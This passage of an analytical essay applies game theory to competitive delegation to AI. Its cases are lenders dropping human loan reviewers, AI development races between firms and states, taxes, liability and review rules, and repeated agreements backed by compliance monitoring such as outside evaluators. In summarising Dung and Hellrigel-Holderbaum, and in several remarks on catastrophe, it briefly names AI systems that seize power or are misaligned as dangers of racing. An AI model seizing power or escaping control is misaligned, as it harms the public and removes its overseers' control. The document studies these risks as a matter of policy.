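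People may also treat a delegate differently from the person behind it. In an online experiment with 3,552 participants, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) found less fairness, trust and cooperation when people interacted with a language model in two-player games. The published version, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, reports that participants delegated 41% of the time when they could do so secretly, and that payoffs did not fall. People were about equally prosocial whether their partner had chosen to use the model or the model had taken over at random, so they seem to have reacted to the model itself rather than to their partner's decision to use it.

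### From pennies to firms and states

The prize in the race experiment was worth £2, and cheating on every die roll earned about 25 cents more than honesty. A lender stands to gain millions, but it also risks prosecution and the loss of its licence. Larger stakes could therefore make dishonest delegation either more common or less common, and the laboratory rates are not estimates of how often firms would delegate dishonestly.

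Organisations also decide differently from anonymous individuals online. A bank has compliance staff who can object and records that investigators can read later. But its executives usually set goals and leave the methods to others, much like participants who turned the dial towards profit. The effect of vague instructions therefore seems more likely to apply to firms than any particular percentage from the experiments. There is less reason to expect the same effect in states, since none of these participants had to answer to voters or prepare for an attack.

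None of these experiments reproduces the full lender model. The race has a positional prize but no shared loss or delegation, the shared-target games have a collective loss but no rivalry for customers, and the die task has no rival. A closer test would let participants choose between checking an AI system's work and letting it act alone, and each player's unchecked errors would also reduce the other's payoff. By changing only h, the experimenter could make the game a deadlock, a prisoner's dilemma or a game in which checking is the dominant strategy. If people delegated equally often in all three, the payoffs would have little effect on their choices, as seems to have happened in the race at 60% and 90% risk.

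## Is competitive delegation really a dilemma?

Competitive delegation is a prisoner's dilemma only if three things are true:

1. Delegating pays each principal whatever its rivals do.
2. Much of the harm falls on others.
3. Mutual delegation leaves the principals worse off than mutual restraint.

The claim about harm follows from the other two. If a lender always gains by delegating, yet both lenders are worse off once both have done so, each must have been harmed by the other's delegation. The claim is still worth testing separately, because it is easier to find out who pays for a bad loan than how two lenders would have fared if both had kept their reviewers.

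The table shows which game results if one of the claims is false. The examples use b = 2 and r = 3 unless stated otherwise.

| What turns out to be false | Resulting game | Lender example |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating pays when the rival retains | Stag hunt | h = 6, and one careless lender does all the damage |
| Delegating pays when the rival delegates | Chicken | h = 6, and the damage comes only if both are careless |
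| Delegating ever pays | Harmony | h = 12, with damage in proportion |
| Harm falls on others | No dilemma, because each lender's best choice is also best for both | r = 0, and each lender bears all the damage it does |
| Mutual delegation is worse than mutual restraint | Deadlock | h = 1 |

### When carelessness hurts only the careless

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that much of the harm falls on others. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point to self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and had the best safety outcomes. Cruise deployed more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was one reason some of these companies did better than others.

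Three companies are a small sample, and customers alone did not decide the outcome. Cruise fell behind largely because a regulator took away its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation played only a small part, but they credit the constant threat of losing a licence with keeping companies in check.

If borrowers could see careless lending as easily as a car crash, a lender that dropped its reviewers would lose customers to its rival, and r would be negative. With b = 2, r = −3 and h = 4, a lender that delegates saves 2, loses 3 in customers and bears 2 of the damage. That leaves it 3 worse off whatever its rival does, so both lenders keep their reviewers, which is also the best outcome for both.

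Competition to look careful can lead lenders to delegate too little. If better AI cut h to 1, both lenders would gain 1 by delegating together, but either would lose 1.5 by delegating first. To avoid looking careless, each would keep reviewers it no longer needed. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the bad outcome is that neither delegates.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about states. A country that fails to regulate the use of AI suffers most of the resulting accidents itself, so it gains little by being lax. They compare this to nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, never set off an arms race. Their argument leaves out military AI, where one state's carelessness can start a war that also harms its rival.

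### Losses that build up out of sight

Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample to their own argument. Recommendation algorithms may have done widespread harm, but researchers still disagree about how much, and it is extremely hard to trace a harm to one company's product. Competition from TikTok pressured its rivals to rely on recommendations more, not less.

Some lending mistakes can be traced, while others go unnoticed by the people they harm. An investor can eventually trace a bad loan to the lender that made it, much as an investigator can trace a crash to a car. But an applicant whom an AI wrongly refused never finds out that a loan officer would have approved the loan.

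Delay can hide a loss even from the lenders. Suppose delegating saves each lender 2 a year from the start, but a shared loss of 6 a year each begins in year six, once the experienced officers have gone. After five years each lender is 10 better off and the game looks like deadlock, but after ten years each is 10 worse off. If nobody has trained new officers by then, the lenders cannot quickly reverse their mistake. Similarly, any single round of the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* looked like deadlock, though the whole race could be a stag hunt.

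A loss can also be too diffuse for any user to notice. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) models people who can do their share of a joint project themselves, leave it to AI or contribute nothing. The value of AI's work falls as more people rely on it, but one person's choice barely changes that value, so nobody has much reason to take the loss into account. Unlike most of the race models, this model is about using AI rather than developing it.

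### Whether everyone loses

Even a large shared loss creates no dilemma if AI saves the lenders more than that, so that b exceeds h.

Writers on AI races often assume that all competitors would be better off with mutual restraint. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that all states, including the current leaders, should prefer coordinated restraint to a race that none can be sure of winning. It cites surveys in which substantial minorities of AI researchers gave non-negligible odds to extremely bad outcomes. It also predicts that AI's benefits will arrive even under restraint, but doesn't account for what is lost by waiting for them.

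Catalini and colleagues describe the race between states as a prisoner's dilemma. In their formula, a state's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, so racing makes a state more secure whatever its rival does. But if racing adds 1 to each state's capability, mutual racing changes each state's security by 1 − ψ. When ψ is below 1, both states are more secure than if neither had raced, so by this measure alone the game is a deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma then depends on the danger of misaligned AI, which Catalini and colleagues discuss but leave out of the formula.

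### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Three recent papers argue that restraint can serve each side's own interests. All three concern developing AI.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) challenge the view that a state should hurry to build AGI before its rivals do. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that this view implies, using payoffs that only rank the outcomes, and change one payoff at a time.

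| Stage of the argument | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Mutual racing is more dangerous than it looks | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The winner may not dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| Restraint brings gains from cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

The dangers include AI systems that seize power, people who misuse obedient ones, and wars to stop a rival from finishing first. Technical work on alignment would address only the first, and racing makes that work harder because researchers have less time to learn from each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it.

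Supporters of racing expect AGI to let the winner overpower everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this may require a very large lead, which rivals could prevent by stealing the leading model or sabotaging data centres.

At that stage, a government still has reason to race, because racing does as well as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one. The game becomes a stag hunt only when R rises from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. This is somewhat circular, because the states need to trust each other to cooperate, but the payoff that would justify their trust is calculated as if they already did.

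A stronger argument, suggested in a footnote in the paper, is that outcomes such as human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. P would then be lower than S. Restraint would be best whatever the rival did if the other payoffs were those in the last row, and the game would be chicken if they were those in the first row.

The argument about time applies to delegation, since a lender that replaces its AI every three months learns less about each system's mistakes than one that keeps it for two years. The argument about domination hardly applies, because a lender does not expect faster approvals to give it permanent control of the market.

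### Leaders and laggards

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause. Dung is a co-author, and two others are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it can be shown to be safe.

In the model, two states each choose to race or pause, and exactly one of them wins. The outcome is safe if the winner paused, but if it raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe for both states, based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and the harm from a catastrophe is C.

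Let p be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and let s be 0.85, the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B is (1 − s)/σ and σ measures uncertainty about the outcome. It prefers to pause if its rival pauses when:

C > W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − p)/(1 − s) − 1

It prefers to pause even if its rival races when:

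C > sW(e^B − 1)(1 − p)/(1 − s) − 1

The table applies these formulas to a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with σ = 0.1.

| Chance of winning if both act alike | Pauses if the rival pauses when C exceeds | Pauses even if the rival races when C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| 27% | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| 88% | 0 | 1.4 |

The state more likely to win is more willing to pause because extra speed adds less to its chances. Suppose C is 3. Two evenly matched states are then in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call "Trust". If one state has an 88% chance of winning and the other 12%, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this game "Subversion".

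Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, but the added risk of catastrophe leaves it only 0.03 better off. The leader loses 0.43, so it could easily compensate the laggard for pausing. The two states face different games, and a treaty designed to build trust would not solve the problem, because the laggard would race even if it trusted the leader completely.

Lenders of unequal size can face the same split. Suppose delegating earns each lender 5 before damage, including 3 from customers taken from the other. Each lender that delegates causes 8 in damage, of which the large lender bears 6.4 and the small one 1.6. The large lender would lose 1.4 by delegating, so it keeps its reviewers whatever its rival does. The small one drops its reviewers and gains 3.4, while the large one loses 9.4 as a result.

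Both thresholds fall when winning matters less or the outcome is less certain. For evenly matched states, doubling σ lowers them from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

The model's assumptions favor pausing, however. Even if both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, safely and without delay. Mutual racing is therefore worse for both than mutual pausing, whatever the value of C. A real moratorium would postpone the benefits, and a state that expected great benefits might prefer a mutual race.

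Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as evidence. But this evidence does not show that any government fears a catastrophe more than it wants to win. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, has "Winning the Race" in its title.

### Restraint between firms that can respond

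*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that risk losing all future profits in a disaster whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. They can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Safety research advances at a fraction g of full speed.

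The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means advancing no faster than safety research. If the disaster rate is a constant λ whenever the leader is ahead, there are three possibilities:

- When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms earn more by racing, and they cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- When λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the firms prefer pacing.
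- When λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but perpetual racing is not.

The lower limit is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow down. The upper limit is what a firm gives up by slowing down alone. If α is 30% a year, β is 25% and g is one half, the limits are 2.5% and 15% a year.

Between those limits, the firms would be in a prisoner's dilemma if each had to choose one speed permanently. Whether its rival raced or paced, a firm would gain more profit from racing than it would lose from the added risk. Pacing is possible because each firm can respond if the other speeds up.

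Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product. But a hidden lead is worth less when the technology is more dangerous, so pacing can survive even if progress stays hidden for longer. With these growth rates and profits discounted at 10% a year, progress can stay hidden for up to about six months before pacing fails when the disaster rate is 3% a year, 19 months when it is 4%, and nine years when it is 10%.

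These limits do not apply to lending, where careless approvals are more likely to cause gradual losses than one disaster that ends both businesses. But it still matters whether each lender can respond to what the other does. Two lenders could agree to expand automatic approvals no faster than they learned to check them, provided each could soon tell if the other went faster. At present, a lender cannot easily see how many of its rival's loans nobody has reviewed.

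### Believing in the wrong game

In the stag hunt with b = 2, r = 3 and h = 6, a lender should keep its reviewers only if it is more than 5/6 sure that its rival will. Suppose both lenders know these payoffs, but each thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the other believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma and will therefore delegate. Neither can then be more than 3/4 sure that its rival will keep its reviewers, so both delegate, and each ends up with −4 instead of 0. Each sees its rival delegate, just as a player in a prisoner's dilemma would, so neither learns anything that would change its mind.

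Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear the same effect between states. A state that starts racing may convince its rival that it has to race too, which would make the belief in a race self-fulfilling.

Some evidence of such mistakes comes from the Cold War. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) surveyed US senators and people who stood in for Soviet leaders. The results suggested a "perceptual dilemma", in which both sides may prefer mutual disarmament but each thinks the other would rather arm alone.

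In a second paper with the same title, Plous (1987) compared two strategies experimentally. Matching the other player's choices from the start kept the conflict going in both a perceptual dilemma and a true prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating unconditionally at first and then matching produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma. A lender unsure which game it is in could therefore restore review for some of its loans and learn something from its rival's response.

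Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model how much trust two AI developers need to avoid a race. Each firm can permanently stop development, but its rival learns of this only after a delay, and each fears that the other may be a type that never stops. Two rational firms would both be better off stopping together, but when trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.

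In one of the paper's numerical examples, the formulas imply that this happens if each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other is rational. Between 9% and 17%, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. The required trust is low because the technology in the example is extremely dangerous. Learning about a rival's decision sooner does not always help, since it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

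Executives' statements reveal little about which game they are in. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused. A player in a stag hunt would say that, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma might too, because it gains if its rivals pause. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas similarly argue that when automating is the dominant strategy, every firm can agree that restraint would raise profits and still have reason to automate.

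### Whose losses count

The three claims concern only the principals' payoffs, and counting the public can reverse the conclusion. With b = 2, r = 3 and h = 1, two lenders that both delegate each gain 1, so they have no dilemma. But if their systems' mistakes cost borrowers 5, the lenders and borrowers together lose 3. With h = 4, the lenders are in a prisoner's dilemma and each loses 2. But if borrowers gain 10 from faster loans, the two groups together gain 6, and a regulator that helped the lenders avoid delegating would reduce the total payoff.

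The difference is greatest when the danger is a catastrophe. In the example for *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both firms would prefer to race with a 2% chance of disaster each year, or 18% over ten years, because a disaster costs them only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted society's losses would find restraint easier to sustain.

States that pursue their own interests take more of these losses into account than firms do, but not all of them. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a third country with no chance of winning would want both rivals to pause whenever C is above zero.

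## Taxes, liability and rules that change the payoffs

A government that wants both lenders to keep their reviewers can change what a lender gains by dropping them, even if the lenders don't trust each other. With b = 2, r = 3 and h = 4, a lender gains 3 by switching to delegation whatever its rival does, so a charge of more than 3 for switching makes keeping reviewers the dominant strategy. An unconditional grant of 3 to each lender raises every payoff in the table by 3, so both lenders still delegate.

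### Six remedies for over-automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas apply this test to six remedies. In their seven-firm example, where each firm automates 65% of its tasks instead of the jointly best 35%, an automated task costs the firm 0.05 in sales and its rivals 0.30. The automation tax charges the firm for its rivals' part:

tax = ℓ(1 − 1/N) = 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30

With k = 1, the firm now stops automating at 0.70 − 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.35, which is the joint optimum. Economists call this kind of tax Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou.

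The table compares it with the other five. The sizes of the retraining, shareholding and severance schemes are invented.

| Remedy | Separate choice | Joint optimum | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Automation tax of 0.30 | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| Basic income | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Retraining that doubles the share of lost wages recovered, to 60% | 67% | 50% | 17 |
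| Workers receive half of all profits | 64% | 35% | 29 |
| Workers bargain for severance worth 20% of the wage | 46% | 25% | 21 |

A basic income goes to everyone, so it adds the same amount to a firm's sales however much the firm automates. It may even widen the gap, because higher profits attract new firms and each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales. Wage insurance, by contrast, goes only to displaced workers, so like retraining it reduces the sales lost with each automated task.

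A tax on profits shrinks gains and losses in the same proportion. Under a 30% profit tax, a firm that goes back to 35% alone still loses about 3.2% of its old wage bill, compared with 4.5% without the tax.

Retraining closes the gap only if displaced workers recover their whole wage. Shareholding helps less, since workers spend only half their income in the sector. Even if workers received all the profits, firms would still automate 61% of their tasks. A firm also wouldn't share profits voluntarily, because only about 7p of each pound it gave away would come back in sales.

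Bargaining between a firm and its workers doesn't address most of the damage, which falls on rival firms' owners. Bargaining among the firms could address it, but each firm would gain by breaking the deal.

At 35% automation, each firm pays 10.5% of its old wage bill in tax, which leaves it 4.4% worse off than before it automated anything. By comparison, the race left it 1.6% better off. Owners therefore have good reason to lobby against the tax, even though it ends their dilemma, unless the government refunds the money to them in equal lump sums. But that refund would leave the displaced workers with nothing. If the revenue went to the workers instead, it would replace some of the lost spending, and a tax of 0.21 would be enough to cover the rivals' remaining loss.

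The tax office must also know how much each firm has automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think payroll records and procurement audits could give a rough measure, and a rough tax is still useful. A tax at half the correct rate, with the revenue refunded, would recover three quarters of the profit the firms forgo. The rate must be higher if AI is more productive, because the tax must then cancel the gain in market share too. If AI produces 25% more than a worker, a tax of about 0.51 would hold the seven firms at 35%, given the revenue assumed earlier. The analysis covers only lost demand, not administrative costs or political feasibility.

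Most current proposals don't aim to change the payoff from delegating work to AI. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, redistribute gains and pay for oversight. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, would redistribute gains, but it would hardly change how much a firm benefits from automating its next task.

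### Charging for lost oversight

A charge of r + h(1 − 1/n), or 5 at h = 4, makes each of the two lenders count all the harm it does to the other. Any charge above 3 would stop them from delegating, but the formula also works for other values of h. At h = 1 it gives a charge of 3.5, and the lenders still delegate, as they should, because both gain. A regulator that wrongly kept the charge at 5 would stop them. At h = 4, a charge of 2.9 would change nothing, because each lender has only two options and cannot cut back a little. Mistakes therefore matter more here than in the automation model, and h is much harder to estimate than ℓ.

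**Strict liability** makes a lender pay for the harm it causes, even if no one can prove it was careless. A lender that delegates would owe its rival 2, so its gain from switching falls from 3 to 1, and it still switches. The remaining gain comes from r, because courts don't make a lender pay for winning customers. Full liability prevents delegation only when h exceeds b + r, which is 5. When h is between 2 and 5, the lenders stay in a prisoner's dilemma even if every victim is fully compensated. To prevent delegation when h is 4, courts would have to award more than one and a half times the harm, or more than seven and a half times if only one claim in five succeeded.

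Liability also deters less when a loss exceeds the lender's assets, and it deters the poorest lenders least. Let h be 6, and suppose the rival's expected loss of 3 comes from a 5% chance of losing 60. A lender that could pay the full 60 would expect to lose 1 by delegating. A lender with assets of only 20 would expect to pay 1 in liability, and so to gain 1 by delegating.

**Compulsory insurance** can restore the missing 40. But an insurer that cannot tell which lenders have someone review the loans will charge them all the same premium, which, like a basic income, would not affect their choice. Catalini and colleagues therefore want standard incident reports and auditable records first. They would require firms whose AI agents exceed set levels of autonomy to buy insurance or hold capital in proportion to the possible harm. They also warn that private insurers may be unable to cover the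 systemic effects of very advanced AI. Lenders that all rent one vendor's system pose a smaller version of this problem, because they would all file claims at once.

Under a **minimum-review rule**, the regulator doesn't have to put a price on harm, but it still needs a penalty. If inspectors catch one offender in five, the fine must exceed 15 to outweigh a gain of 3. A lender that cannot pay 15 can still lose its licence, so this rule depends less on a firm's assets than liability does.

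The rule's weakness is that inspectors can count reviews more easily than they can judge their quality. If both lenders keep their officers but the officers approve everything without reading it, each lender gives up its savings of 2 and still suffers the damage of 4. Each then ends up with −4 or worse, and both would be better off with no rule and no reviewers. Inspectors could catch this by planting forged applications, as a lender can.

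**Public funding of training** addresses the shortage of reviewers. In the earlier example, ten lenders trained two juniors each when four would have been best for the group. A grant of £45,000 per junior, equal to the benefit other lenders expect from her, would make each lender train four. But it would not make lenders use the reviewers they had trained. For that, the government would have to pay each lender more than £3 million a year to keep its reviewers at work. A charge of that size would have the same effect on the lender's choice.

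| Measure | What someone must observe | How a lender can evade it | If losses exceed its assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The harm, and which lender caused it | Keep few assets, or lend through a subsidiary | Victims bear the rest, and the lender takes less care |
| Compulsory insurance | Whether the lender reviews its loans | Mislead the insurer, or buy thin cover abroad | The insurer pays up to the policy limit |
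| Minimum review | Whether officers really read the files | Approve without reading | The rule still binds, but compensates nobody |
| Funded training | How many reviewers qualify | Claim for staff it would have trained anyway | Victims bear the rest |

Liability requires the most information after harm has occurred. A court can trace a forged payslip to one lender, but it would struggle to determine which lender raised funding costs across the whole region. Review rules and insurance can work earlier, provided that someone can inspect the lender's internal operations.

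### When help backfires

A government could instead tax computing power, which is easier to measure than oversight. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their computing power between performance and safety, and finds that more expensive computing can make a race either safer or more dangerous.

In one of their examples, safety and performance both grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, but better performance also makes a system harder to keep safe. A parameter, θ, measures how much harder. If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of:

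2^((1 − θ)/2)

A tax that makes everyone buy less computing power improves safety at θ = 2, where the odds fall by 29%, but does harm at θ = 0.5, where they rise by 19%. The effect reverses at θ = 1. These results come from computer solutions at many chosen settings, without a general proof, and they concern building AI. A lender faces a similar problem if it uses one AI to approve loans and another to check them, since a tax on computing makes both more expensive. A charge on each unreviewed approval would not discourage checking.

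Subsidies are just as difficult to use well. A small subsidy for a single developer can make the race more dangerous. A very large one makes it safe, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. Jensen and colleagues note that a large subsidy may fail if developers value performance for its own sake. Helping the more cautious developer can also backfire, because its rival may neglect safety to keep up.

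More recent policy has moved towards taxing inputs. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. They expect such taxes to encourage more efficient computing, but also to move some computing to places with lower taxes.

A windfall clause, a pledge to give away enormous profits, resembles a profit tax but can change behaviour. In the two-team race described earlier, a leader 0.2 ahead with enmity of 0.5 chose a safety level of 0.4. The formulas of Bova and colleagues show what happens if the winner must give away 71% of the prize and each team regards a donation to good causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. Losing is then much less bad for a team than before, and the leader can choose full safety and still win. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71, even after the donation.

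The result depends on how much the firms value the donations. If they considered a donation as bad as a disaster, the pledge would shrink the winner's and loser's payoffs in the same proportion and, like a profit tax, change nothing. In this example, the leader gains from some pledge only if it considers a donation less than about 71% as bad as a disaster. A leader far enough ahead to be fully safe has nothing to gain, so it may refuse to sign. The winner might also become powerful enough to ignore the pledge.

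### Europe's postponed oversight rules

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a review rule for real lenders. It classifies assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Article 26 requires the firms that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but neither article requires a loan officer to approve each loan.

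These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which the National Law Review notes include credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The amendment also softened a duty that already applied. Firms must now take measures to help their staff understand AI well enough, but no longer have to ensure that they do.

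Some systems may avoid the high-risk rules for longer. If a vendor puts a credit-scoring system on the market before December 2027, the rules will cover it only after a significant change to its design. The vendor can even keep selling the same model to new customers. This gives vendors a reason to release systems early and delay redesigning them, perhaps even when a redesign would make them easier to oversee. Much will depend on whether regulators count routine retraining as a significant change. Vendors that decide their own system is not high-risk must still register it, according to Freshfields, so regulators will at least know which systems to check.

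The Act also covers foreign companies that put AI on the EU market, as Cooley points out, but not a rival that does business only elsewhere. Suppose one of the two lenders is in Europe and the other is not subject to European rules, while both depend on the same investors. If Europe requires its lender to keep its reviewers, that lender's payoff falls from −2 to −5, and the outsider's rises from −2 to 3. Their combined payoff rises by 2, but a government that counted only its own lender would scrap the rule.

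A border charge above 3, the same threshold as at home, can fix this if the outsider wants European customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest a similar adjustment for their automation tax, modelled on carbon policy, since a tax in one country could push automation abroad. Catalini and colleagues propose that democracies jointly restrict AI services that lack a safety certificate. Both ideas work only if the rival wants to sell something, so they don't apply to a state that hands military decisions to AI.

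## Agreements that rivals have reason to keep

No regulator has authority over two rival states, and lenders in different countries may answer to governments that do not cooperate. Such rivals will restrain themselves only if each gains more by keeping an agreement than by breaking it. This can happen when they expect to deal with each other again.

Suppose the two lenders with b = 2, r = 3 and h = 4 make a new choice every year. They agree to keep their reviewers, and each warns that if the other ever drops them, it will delegate for good. Game theorists call this threat of permanent retaliation a grim trigger. A lender that keeps the agreement gets 0 every year. One that breaks it gets 3 in the first year and −2 in every later year. If δ is the weight a lender puts on next year's profit relative to this year's, breaking the agreement is worth:

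3 − 2δ/(1 − δ)

The agreement can last if both lenders give next year's profit a weight, δ, of at least 0.6. Each can believe the other's threat to delegate in return, because delegating is the best reply to a rival that delegates. But the agreement would fail if both knew the year in which it would end. Neither would have a future to protect in the final year, so both would delegate then. That would leave nothing to protect in the year before, and so on back to the start.

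With ten lenders, the required weight rises to 0.70, because a lender that cheats bears less of the damage and gains 4.6 instead of 3. The punishment is also clumsier, because hurting one cheat requires the other nine lenders to drop their own reviewers and suffer the damage themselves.

### A race that may end in any round

Abraham and colleagues extend their one-shot race in the same way. Two countries choose between the baseline and accelerated pace in every round. With probability p, AGI does not arrive and they choose again. Otherwise one country develops AGI, both receive the payoffs of the one-shot race, and the game ends.

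In each round without AGI, the countries earn interim returns: C each if both stay at the baseline, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. Let r again be (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from accelerating alone, and c the shared cost. Rearranged, their condition for a grim trigger to sustain restraint is:

c + (C − D)p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)r + p(F − D)

Without interim returns, this condition simplifies to c > (1 − p)r. The one-shot race required c > r, so repetition multiplies the threshold for c by 1 − p, the chance that AGI arrives before the rival can respond to cheating. With r = 2 and c = 1, the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, but restraint can last in the repeated game if AGI has less than a 50% chance of arriving in any one round.

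The length of a round therefore matters a great deal. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AGI arrives within a year. In this example, countries cannot sustain restraint if they learn of each other's pace once a year, but they can if they learn of it every six months, because the chance that AGI arrives within six months is only about 37%.

Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is possible whenever p is high enough, provided mutual restraint pays more than mutual acceleration (C > D). That condition is doubtful, since AI companies sell each new system along the way and may earn more when everyone accelerates. In the example, no value of p would sustain restraint if mutual acceleration paid 0.5 more per round than mutual restraint and accelerating alone paid no more than mutual acceleration.

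### Gains that retaliation cannot take back

A country that has won the race no longer has reason to fear its rival's acceleration. Lenders can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a lender breaks the agreement and the customers it wins in the first year never go back. Once its rival also delegates, the lender still saves 2, keeps its 3 from those customers and loses 4 to the damage, so it gains 1 every year from then on. It would then break the agreement however patient it was. Restraint is possible only if the lender would lose more than a third of those customers back to its rival.

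A hidden head start works similarly in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh. If safety research advances at half of full speed, a firm that secretly races for a year gains a lead worth six months of progress. Its rival can start racing when it finds out, but both then move at the same speed, so the lead remains.

Irreversible restraint can be a problem too. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops development can never restart, so it cannot punish a rival that carries on. It must rely on the rival noticing and stopping as well. Until then, its profits shrink as the rival pulls ahead, and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever is an equilibrium, even when the firms know each other to be rational.

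### Compliance monitoring

Before a lender can retaliate, it has to know that its rival has cheated. This requires compliance monitoring, which is checking whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. Here, each lender has to find out whether officers at the other firm read the files.

The agreement can survive slow monitoring if lenders are patient. A lender that cheats unnoticed for L years earns 3 in each of them, so the agreement holds only if δ^L is at least 0.6. It can also survive inspections that sometimes miss a breach. If inspections have the same probability each year of catching a continuing breach, that probability must be at least 1.5(1 − δ)/δ.

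| Weight on profit one year ahead | Longest delay before the rival finds out | Lowest yearly chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.8 years | 17% |
| 0.8 | 2.3 years | 38% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 years | 64% |

An executive who expects to change jobs soon may act as if the weight were 0.7 or lower, even if the bank's owners are more patient. The number of lenders also matters. If one of two lenders cheats, the other loses 5 and will surely ask why, but if one of ten cheats, each of the others loses about 0.7 and could mistake the loss for the result of a bad year.

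False alarms are expensive under a grim trigger. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a mistaken report convinces both lenders that the agreement is over. With a weight of 0.9, these mistakes would cost each lender an expected 6.2 in today's money, compared with 20 if they had delegated from the start. If they instead retaliated for three years and then returned to the agreement, the expected cost would fall to 2.2, and cheating still would not pay. But a lender that has dismissed its officers may be unable to return after three years, so the milder threat works only if both sides can rebuild their review desks.

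Fudenberg and Koh suggest that AI developers could shorten delays by letting outside evaluators, such as staff of the nonprofit METR, follow their internal research. Two developers have since partly done this. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

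These evaluators inspect developers but do not enforce any agreement between them, and there is no shared speed limit to check. The redactions may also remove what a rival would most want to know. When METR estimated in November how fast Anthropic's models were improving, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. If the two developers agreed on a limit, METR might report only whether each had exceeded it, which would reveal much less.

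### Two treaties

Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as examples of adversaries restraining themselves when they face a shared danger, but the two have very different records.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. None of them has carried out such a test since. Other countries could detect an atmospheric explosion from its fallout, usually within days, so a country that cheated could expect a quick response. It would also have gained little, because the treaty allowed underground tests. The negotiators did not ban those, partly because they could not agree on inspections to tell small explosions from earthquakes. The treaty survived even though France and China did not sign it and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China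 until 1980.

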